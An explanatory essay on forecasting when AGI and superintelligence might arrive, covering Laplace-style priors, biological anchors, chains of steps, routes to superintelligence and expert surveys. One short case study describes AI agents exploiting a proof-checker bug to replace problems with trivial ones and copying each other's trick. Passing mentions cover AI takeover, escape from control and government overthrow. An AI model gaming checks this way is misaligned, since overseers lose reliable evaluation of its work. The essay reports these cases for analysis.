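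### Seventy years without AGI

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. His answer was (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2). We can apply this rule to AI by treating each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, as a failed attempt at AGI. After 70 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 72, and the chance within ten years is 12%.

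In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson pointed out that Laplace's rule makes absurd predictions about the early years of AI research. It gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% in the first ten. The answer also depends on the unit of time. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

Davidson replaced the 50% with a number that the forecaster chooses, the first-trial probability f. In his standard version, the chance of success in the next year, after m years of failure, is 1 ÷ (1/f + m). The chance of success within the next n years is

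n ÷ (1/f + m + n − 1)

For example, let f be 1/300 and m be 70. The chance of failure is 369/370 in the first year, 370/371 in the second, and so on up to 378/379 in the tenth. When these are multiplied, the intermediate terms cancel, so the chance of failing in all ten years is 369/379 and the chance of success within ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. With the same m, the chance of success is 0.9% if f is 1/1000 and 7.8% if f is 1/50.

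At an f of 1/300, the 70 years of failure lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, so the common argument that AGI can't be close because people have tried for decades is weak. To get a figure below 1%, a forecaster has to believe that AGI looked extremely hard before anyone started. With an f of 1/1000, the chance of success reaches 50% only after 999 years of work.

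The starting year matters mainly when f is high. Davidson considered starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. That would raise the ten-year figure from 7.8% to 12% at an f of 1/50, but only from 2.6% to 3.0% at 1/300. One could also start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work, which gives almost no chance of AGI soon if every year counts equally. Because technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, Davidson also tried weighting each year by its technological progress, and the seven millennia before 1956 then counted as only 139 years of failure.

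### Counting effort instead of years

Counting years gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. Davidson therefore also tried counting each 1% increase in total research to date as one attempt. He assumed that his values of f suited a field whose total research grows 4.3% a year, the average growth of the American research workforce from 1930 to 2014. Based on published papers, AI research had grown about 11% a year, so each calendar year of it counted as about 2.5 ordinary years. The past 70 years then count as 174 years of failure, and the next ten as 25 years of new attempts. Counting this way raises the estimate, because the extra attempts increase it by more than the extra failures reduce it.

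Davidson then did the same for the computing power used in the largest training run. He assumed that about five doublings of computing power were worth one doubling of research. Because computing power has grown so fast, including it raises his estimate further. The table applies his method to the ten years after 2026. Its last column assumes that training compute grows 3.75-fold a year, the rate implied by Genewein and colleagues' figures for hardware and spending.

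| First-trial probability | Counting years | Counting research | Counting computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 5.0% | 11% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 10% | 18% |

Growth of 3.75-fold a year for ten years would make the largest training run about 550,000 times as large as today's. If spending levelled off now and only hardware kept improving, the 11% estimate would fall to 3.5%. Most of the increase from counting computing power therefore depends on a forecast that investment will keep growing.

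In 2021, Davidson's central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% based on years, 8% based on research and 15% based on computing power. He set the weights by intuition, weighting the three equally and giving a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible. This produced an overall estimate of 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%, and 20% by 2100. He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the 8% would fall to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would remain.

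### Which past cases are comparable

Everything so far depends on f. To choose f, a forecaster needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to AGI to supply a starting probability. AGI belongs to many such classes, and they give different probabilities.

Davidson thought the most informative class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 major advances, which took a median of 75 years. The list suggests an f of 1/300 or even 1/50, depending on how much one allows for the failed projects it leaves out. Technologies that transformed work and society suggest a lower f. If there have been only two in history, the yearly chance of another is small, and the yearly chance of AGI is smaller still. Davidson put the upper limit from this class at 1/130. Famous mathematical conjectures have the best data. The chance that someone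 settles a given open conjecture in the next year is about 1 in 170, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

Earlier waves of AI are another possible reference class. If today's boom is the third, after those of the 1960s and the 1980s, a sceptic can point out that both earlier booms ended in disappointment. But two cases are very few, and Laplace's rule, which gave a 1 in 72 chance when we counted years, gives 1 in 4 when we count booms. An optimist can reply that the earlier waves had far too little computing power to count as real attempts. The historical record can't settle this disagreement, which is the same as the one over whether to start counting in 1956 or 2000.

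*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) is the most extensive attempt to weigh such classes against each other. It covers whether superhuman AI would cause human extinction or take over human resources, not when it would arrive, so its figures can't serve as a prior for superintelligence. They do show how much the choice of class matters. If AI is like a newly arrived intelligent species, the relevant figure is the share of existing species that such arrivals have wiped out, which ranges from 0 to 67% across the cases. If AI is like other proposed threats to human survival, such as asteroids and bioweapons, no estimate is above 0.056%.

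The method of averaging also affects the estimate. Freitas-Groff gave less weight to cases that seemed less relevant. For intelligent species, the arithmetic mean was 6.7% and the geometric mean was 0.5%. The geometric mean was much lower because a few tiny values pull it down sharply. Across all the classes, the estimated chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how they were combined.

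Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it and the argument makes no progress. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. That seems right for AGI's arrival as well. When we count years, Davidson's point estimates and his lowest bound for ambitious technologies (1/3000) put the chance of AGI within ten years between 0.3% and 7.8%. The range is wide, but it rules out both one in a million and an even chance as starting points.

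### Biological anchors

The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so another approach is to estimate how much computation it took to produce one. Cotra did this in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) explains Cotra's method. She first estimated how much computation training such an AI would take with 2020 methods, using six weighted comparisons, or anchors. The table measures computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

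| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model gets useful feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
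| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The horizon in the table, which differs from METR's time horizon, is the amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. Cotra considered this horizon the largest source of uncertainty.

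She then estimated when a company could afford each amount. She assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Combining these assumptions with the anchors gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

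Her estimate changed a lot when she used other inputs she considered defensible. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her conservative version had a median of 2090 and a 2% chance by 2036, while her aggressive version had a median of 2040 and a 45% chance by 2036. Her best guess for the chance by 2036 was 18%.

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35% and moved her median to about 2040. AI had progressed faster than she expected, and she now thought that training with short horizons might be enough. Part of the change came from her lowering the bar for what counted as transformative.

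The original forecast erred mainly by underestimating growth in computing power and efficiency. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her estimates of spending and prices were close, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Cotra wrote that she spent less time on this input than on any other, and she based it mainly on a study of image recognition.

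The assumed growth rate has a large effect on the forecast date. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor was a hundred billion times higher. Closing that gap takes about 20 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but less than 11 at 10.7-fold. Making the anchor a thousand times higher adds only three to five years. A later version of the model with corrected growth rates gives a date of about 2030.

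The original model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts. Astral Codex Ten attributes this overconfidence partly to the use of single fixed values for inputs such as efficiency growth. If Cotra had used a range of growth rates, the model would have given early dates a higher probability.

### Whether the brain is a useful guide

The most basic objection is that the brain's computation is weak evidence of how much AI needs. Yudkowsky argued that the anchors were arbitrary and that new methods would make the calculation irrelevant. Evolution and engineers search for solutions in different ways, so an engineer may find a route that needs far less computation, or may fail even with far more.

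Davidson estimates that the brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. Epoch AI notes that Google trained its PaLM model with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and PaLM did not transform the economy. Cotra's lifetime anchor is 10,000 times higher than Davidson's figure, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but the size of the adjustment is a judgement about engineering that facts about the brain don't settle.

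Brains also work under different constraints from AI models. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed to a 2022 finding that a smaller language model trained on more data can do better than a larger one trained with the same computation. A company can collect more data, but an animal would need to live longer or have faster neurons to learn from more. AI might therefore match people with a model much smaller than a brain. Another commenter replied that total computation matters more than model size, in which case the lifetime and evolution anchors would be less affected.

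Astral Codex Ten defends the anchors on different grounds, arguing that the very high and very low ones roughly cancel out and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast. By early 2026, no new method of the kind Yudkowsky expected had replaced today's. But this doesn't show that the anchors were correct, because their average may have been reasonable by luck, as the retrospective acknowledges. More recent models have largely stopped using the brain to estimate how much compute is needed. The AI Futures Project, for instance, initially based its compute requirement on METR's measured time horizons.

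Defenders of the method also claim less for it than critics often assume. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky agreed that nobody would build transformative AI in the way the model assumes, and that computing power was probably not the only obstacle. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky's response to Yudkowsky, also treats the model as one input to a forecast, useful for showing which probabilities would be hard to defend. The model implied that by 2060 companies could afford almost any training run anyone thought necessary, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky therefore gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060 and thought anything from 25 to 75% was defensible. For 2036, the defensible range was 10 to 50%.

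This reply works better for late dates than for early ones. If computing power becomes extremely plentiful, someone who still expects no transformative AI has to explain what else would prevent it. But the method doesn't rule out a better algorithm that needs much less computation, as Karnofsky acknowledged. The bounds also depend on the growth rates that turned out to be wrong. Starting from GPT-3's level, effective compute reaches the evolution anchor around 2051 if it grows 3.6-fold a year, but around 2037 if it grows 10.7-fold. The same argument would therefore now support considerably higher probabilities for the 2030s.

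### How far current evidence should outweigh the prior

Davidson designed his priors for an imaginary person who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived. A forecaster today should also take into account AI's recent achievements and the trend in time horizons, which that person would know nothing about. The table shows how the three ten-year probabilities based on counting years change with the strength of this evidence. A strength of 10 means that today's AI progress is ten times as likely if AGI arrives within ten years as if it doesn't.

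| Strength of the evidence | Starting at 0.9% | Starting at 2.6% | Starting at 7.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 21% | 46% |
| 100 | 48% | 73% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 96% | 99% |

The choice of prior still changes the answer fivefold when the evidence has a strength of 10, but it hardly matters at 1,000. Even a strength of 100 is a lot to claim, though, and it is easy to reach by counting the same evidence several times. Three measures of progress with a strength of 5 each would have a combined strength of 125 if they were fully independent, but only 5 if they all reflected the same improvement in coding. Time horizons and the Capabilities Index are closely correlated, so the true figure is probably much nearer to 5 than to 125.

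In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best AI would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already half that, and she considered her forecast much too low. She wrote that she no longer saw any solid trend that would rule out fully automated AI research soon. The lack of such a trend isn't strong evidence that it will happen soon, though, and she gave it only a 10% chance in 2026 because AI still seemed worse than people at research judgement and creativity.

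Davidson says his framework is least useful when people can measure what fraction of the way to a goal they have come, as they could for the number of transistors on a chip. AI has steep, well-documented trends but no agreed endpoint, so forecasters should still give the prior some weight. They should give it more weight for superintelligence than for the automation of coding, because an AI that could finish a month of programming alone would be strong evidence that automated coding was close, but much weaker evidence that superintelligence was.

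## Multiplying steps and adding up routes

A forecaster can split the path to advanced AI into steps, estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiply these chances. If three steps have chances of 80%, 70% and 50%, the chance that all three succeed is 28%. The hard part is choosing steps that are necessary and estimating the later ones properly.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

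Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied this method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry for an Open Philanthropy contest. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that does nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. The probabilities they estimated for their ten steps multiply to 0.4%.

| Step, by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
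|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
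| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The cost step lowers the result most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain. They expected hardware to improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years. The remaining thousandfold gap could close only if AGI needed far less computation than a brain. They thought this was possible, because they gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between one ten-thousandth and ten thousand times the brain's computation.

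Their figure for the brain is very high, at least 100,000 times the roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second implied by Davidson's estimate for the first 30 years of life. If Davidson is right, computers had roughly matched the brain's cost-efficiency by 2023, and 16% is much too low.

Transformative AGI is also a different event from superintelligence. An AI could far exceed people at cognitive work while being expensive, scarce and unable to control a robot, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would not count it as transformative AGI. If the steps on cost, robots and mass production are left out, the probabilities of the remaining seven multiply to 9%. This is only a rough figure for expensive AGI, because they estimated some of the seven assuming that the other three had succeeded.

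### The steps in late 2026

The two software steps look more likely than they did in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought fast learning would require new ways to simulate experience or gather it in parallel. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often use artificial practice tasks, have started to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. But models still don't keep learning after training, and Genewein and colleagues count that ability among those still missing for human-level AGI.

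Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023. Price competition explains part of the drop, but they estimate that better algorithms alone make running a model about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, better algorithms would close a thousandfold gap in a little over six years. But these figures are for work that AI can already do, and a more capable system might need much more computation.

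Spending on computing hardware has grown rapidly, which is the kind of expansion the production step requires. Progress in text and code gives little direct evidence about robots. The last five steps have changed less because most of the period to 2043 is still ahead. If the risk of a derailing war is the same every year, three and a half years without one raise the chance of avoiding one from 70% to only about 75%. Calls for a pause have grown, including from the AI Futures Project, which fits Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's prediction that pressure to regulate AI would increase as it improved.

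Someone who now gives 90%, 70% and 60% to the first three steps and leaves the others unchanged gets 3.9%, about ten times the original estimate.

### Why long chains give small numbers

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". The next table shows the effect when every step has the same probability.

| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
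|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

Over ten steps, giving each step a 90% chance instead of 60% raises the product nearly sixtyfold, although either figure could be described as "probably". The number of steps shouldn't matter in itself, because a step with a 60% chance can be split into two with a chance of about 77% each without changing the product. But a forecaster who is comfortable answering 60% may give that answer for both halves, which lowers the product to 36%.

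Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each stage, which made his chance of winning about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

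Yudkowsky identifies three errors. Forecasters often estimate the chance of each step without assuming that the earlier steps succeeded, and even those who try to assume this rarely adjust their estimates enough for a success they have only imagined. They also leave out other ways to reach the goal. Finally, they prefer to give each step a middling probability, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more steps.

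An example shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and building it takes ten steps. Each step has a 90% chance of success if the problem is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. Before anyone has tried, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying the ten chances together gives 0.6%. But each success is evidence that the problem is easy, so the chance of the next success rises to 75% after one and 89% after four. The correct chance that all ten succeed is 17%, nearly thirty times the naive estimate.

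Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They say their estimates depend on the earlier steps, and they would have given a much lower chance of expanding chip production if they had not assumed AGI was on its way. Assuming earlier success can also lower a later estimate, since they thought approaching AGI would make war and harsh regulation more likely. Their production step still seems open to Yudkowsky's criticism, because it depends heavily on how much computation AGI needs. If running costs have already fallen below $25 an hour, AGI probably needs fairly little computation, and their 46% for this step looks low.

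The method has defenders. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had left out alternative routes because they seemed much less likely. He wanted more evidence that decomposition misleads people before anyone called it a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters broke questions down this way all the time. Decomposition also lets readers find the specific number they disagree with, which they can't do with a single overall estimate. The errors Yudkowsky described are reasons to check a chain carefully, but they don't show that any particular chain is wrong.

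### Four routes to superintelligence

A chain of steps is a poor model when there are several ways to succeed. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to superintelligence that all start from AGI, by which they mean AI at about the level of the median person. A forecaster therefore still has to multiply the chance of reaching AGI by the chance that at least one of the routes then works.

The first is scaling, which means more computing power, more data and larger models. Extra computation helps a system search through more possible answers and plans, as in a chess program. But the number of possibilities usually grows far too fast for brute force, so better search methods matter too.

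The second route is a change of paradigm. Genewein and colleagues distinguish gradual extensions of today's methods, such as better memory, from breaks from them, such as new architectures or brain-like hardware. They consider the breaks nearly impossible to forecast.

Superintelligence could also come from a large group of AGIs, none of which is superintelligent alone. Human organisations solve problems that no single member could. AGIs could copy themselves, share what they learn and communicate much faster than people, so an AGI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. It is unclear how much near-identical copies would gain from working together, since human groups benefit from members who know different things.

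The fourth route is recursive improvement, in which AI helps to develop better AI. This is the feedback loop modelled earlier, but Genewein and colleagues extend it beyond better code and chips. AI can also produce data that trains its successors, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess by playing against itself. Groups of AIs can specialise, become more efficient and use the resources they save to grow.

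They list seven frictions that could slow or stop these routes. The last column of the table shows which routes each friction seems most likely to affect, judging by their discussion.

| Friction | What could go wrong | What might offset it | Routes most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Models outgrow the supply of good data | Simulations and data generated by AI | Scaling |
| Resource demand | Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency | Scaling, collectives |
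| Limits of today's paradigm | Large pretrained networks can't reach AGI, even with additions | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help | Scaling |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Many more AI researchers | New paradigms, recursive improvement |
| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human ideas can't form new basic concepts | Learning from direct contact with the world | Scaling, recursive improvement |
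| Evaluation problem | Nobody can test general ability above human level quickly enough | Tests made by AI, open-ended goals such as scientific progress | Recursive improvement |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public backlash lead to limits on AI | Competition between companies and countries | All four |

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the abstraction barrier with a model trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could derive general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation. If today's models have the same limitation, they could learn everything people know and still have difficulty going beyond it. New concepts would also need to be tested in physical experiments, which take time.

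One case study shows how the evaluation problem can arise. Researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. An improvement process that relied on the checker would have rewarded the agents that cheated.

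The growing difficulty of research may matter less if AI does the work. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. A company with AI systems capable of research might run 18 times as many of them within hours by reassigning chips from other work, but they would still have to wait for experiments.

### Dependence between the routes

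If the four routes are independent, at least one succeeds unless all four fail:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄)

If each route has a 20% chance, this gives 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. But the result depends on how the routes are related. Each route has a 20% chance in every row of this table.

| Relation between the routes | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| At most one can succeed | 80% |
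| Independent | 59% |
| Each has a 35% chance in good conditions and 5% in bad ones, and the two conditions are equally likely | 50% |
| A shared obstacle has a 75% chance of blocking them all; otherwise each has an 80% chance | 25% |
| All succeed or fail together | 20% |

Assuming a 60% chance of AGI, the overall probability of superintelligence is 35% if the routes are independent and 12% if they all succeed or fail together.

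The routes may well succeed or fail together. All four need computing power, and a strict international limit on AI could block them all. Genewein and colleagues also note that progress on one route may help the others. For instance, recursive improvement could lead to a new paradigm, and a forecaster who included that success under both routes would count it twice. Scaling and collectives also overlap, because a company with more chips can run more AGIs.

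Other links work in the opposite direction. If scaling reaches a ceiling, researchers will probably put more effort into new paradigms. A large collective might get past an obstacle that stops any single system. Links like these raise the chance that at least one route works, because one route becomes more promising when another fails.

We can't measure any of these links, because nobody has yet seen a route succeed or fail. A forecaster can reduce the problem by treating shared obstacles as separate steps. She might first estimate the chance that no strict limit on AI comes into force and that chips remain plentiful, and then estimate each route's chance of success assuming both are true. The routes may then be closer to independent, but she still has to guess how close.

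Long lists of routes can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post by the forum user TFD, describes the mirror image of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone slightly overestimates the probability of each of many alternatives and combines them into a large total. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, so an enthusiast can raise the estimate by thinking of more routes, just as a sceptic can lower it by thinking of more steps. TFD adds that people rarely do the calculation and usually just call the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, which leaves the overestimate implicit.

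### Whether scaling is enough

One well-known survey result is about scaling up current AI, though it is easy to misread as a verdict on all four routes. It comes from a report on the future of the field that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) explains that 24 experienced researchers worked on it from summer 2024 and received survey responses from 475 others. According to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, 76% thought that adding computing power and data to current AI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

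Survey participants chose which topics to answer, so the 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents. For example, AAAI (2025) reports that only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, meaning robots and other systems that act in the physical world.

More importantly, the question was about scaling, not about whether AGI will arrive. The imaginary forecaster from the beginning, who gave 15% to today's methods and 80% to today's research effort, would have agreed with the majority. Similarly, the report's chapter on embodied AI describes human-level embodied agents as still out of reach, but with no intrinsic obstacle to building them or even better ones.

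Doubters point to abilities that AI may never gain from more text. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that predicting text doesn't give a system the model of the physical world it needs for planning. The AAAI chapter makes a related argument that a system which only reads or watches can't learn how to act, although it doesn't claim that a body is strictly necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 60% of respondents expected at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking to be symbolic, meaning they work with explicit rules and concepts. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who contributed to the report, told New Scientist that the huge investments in scaling had always seemed misplaced to him without a comparable effort to understand how the systems work.

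On the other side, Genewein and colleagues argue that today's approach could make a lot of progress toward superintelligence. In theory, a system that predicted every kind of data well enough and planned with those predictions would approach the highest possible intelligence, and training a large model on varied data is a rough version of the prediction step. They call the argument incomplete, and it doesn't establish how much data or computing power would be enough. They also argue that once AGI exists, running millions of fast copies might be enough for superintelligence even if no single copy improved.

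AI has advanced very quickly since the survey. The rise in METR's time horizons is strong evidence against the view that current methods can't handle long tasks. But models still lack continual learning and fall short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff.

Much of this progress came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer, as well as from larger pretraining runs. Genewein and colleagues agree with the doubters that larger pretraining runs alone won't produce AGI. Respondents who took "current AI" to mean pretrained language models therefore have little reason to change their answers. But reasoning models already existed when the survey took place, and respondents who included them should now give the scaling route a higher chance.

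### When the argument itself is wrong

A probability from any chain of steps assumes that the chain is a sound argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is about one in a million. Almost all of that comes from the possibility of a flaw.

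We might give a 20% chance that the argument behind Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% estimate is unsound. In that case we could use 25% instead, since the contest's judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 25%, or 5.3%, about thirteen times the original estimate. The same correction pulls extreme estimates at the high end towards 25% too. It would lower an estimate of 99% to 84%, but one of 50% only to 45%.

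Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three parts: an adequate background theory, an adequate model based on it, and correct calculations. Even the calculations are wrong fairly often. They cite errors in about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, and in about 88% of real-world spreadsheets that were audited. AI forecasts also rely on much weaker theory than predictions of an asteroid's path, so 20% may be too generous to the argument. An independent argument for the same answer would reduce the correction, but one that shares the first argument's assumptions would reduce it much less.

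### Multiplying very uncertain numbers

Forecasters are often unsure of the probabilities they multiply. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by Bates, examines how this uncertainty affects the estimate for a chain of steps. The essay is about the risk that AGI, once invented, escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, but the mathematics applies to any chain.

Bates asked 42 people to estimate the probability of each of six steps. The average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%. Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and around 5% of them were 50% or higher. The geometric mean was 1.6%.

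The results cluster at the low end because a high factor can't offset a low one. Four factors of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth factor of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%.

Suppose each of six steps has a true chance of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely and the steps independent. The median product has three factors of each, giving 0.9³ × 0.1³, or 0.07%. The mean is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, more than twenty times higher, because a few combinations with mostly high factors raise it. For a single probability, a forecaster should use the mean, since it gives the fair price of a bet on the event. Bates's geometric mean therefore describes a typical result better than it describes the overall risk. The distribution is still useful because it shows that the risk is probably very small but could be large, and that learning more about one uncertain step could change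 the estimate greatly.

Bates's method also combines different people's answers as though they were unrelated. Someone who thinks one step is likely may well think the others are likely too, perhaps for the same reason. If the six chances in the example are either all 90% or all 10%, with equal probability, the mean of their product rises from 1.6% to 27%.

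## Asking experts and pooling their answers

Another way to estimate the probability is to ask many people and combine their answers. This draws on more knowledge than any single forecaster has, and individual mistakes may partly cancel out. But the result depends on who answers, how researchers word the question and how they turn hundreds of different answers into one number.

Few researchers have asked about superintelligence itself. Müller and Bostrom did so in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), as a follow-up to a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues asked a similar follow-up in the 2023 round of ESPAI. For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked Anthropic's staff and American adults mostly the same questions about AI's future.

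Some individuals have also given numbers, including three well-known forecasters whose interviews the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he interviews the head of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI do what people intend. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) features Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The table compares their answers with those of the surveys and of LEAP, the panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

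| When | Who answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | AI researchers (Müller and Bostrom) | HLMI, here AI that does most professions as well as a typical person | 50% by 2040–2050, 90% by 2075 |
| 2012–13 | The same | AI that greatly surpasses every human in most professions, if HLMI exists | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| Autumn 2023 | AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | HLMI, here AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
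| Autumn 2023 | The same | Full automation of labour (FAOL) | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Autumn 2023 | The same | AI vastly better than humans at all professions, if HLMI exists | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2050 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
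| August 2026 | Anthropic staff | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% of them expect it |
| August 2026 | US adults | The same | 39% of them expect it |
| November 2026 | Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows AI down | 1 in 3 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Above 50% |
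| November 2026 | Erdil | The same | About 20% |

### Which differences come from the events

The Anthropic survey asked about the least demanding event. An AI could make one Nobel-level discovery while being poor at most other work, so someone could expect such a discovery by 2030 and still doubt that superintelligence will arrive this century. The 91% and 39% are also shares of people, while the other figures are probabilities. If every employee thought such a discovery was 55% likely, they might all say they expected it, and the result would be 100%.

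Christiano's event, the arrival of an AI able to overthrow a government, concerns power as well as ability. Mowshowitz points out that people use "timelines" to mean several different things, including the time until a capability exists, until AI affects the physical world, and until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Christiano's event is close to the last of these. Such an AI would need skills that an excellent scientific AI might lack, but it might not need to excel at every cognitive task.

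The two HLMI surveys, conducted ten years apart, gave similar dates. Grace and colleagues used a much stricter definition of HLMI, so their respondents were probably more optimistic about the pace of AI progress than Müller and Bostrom's, although the two samples also differed.

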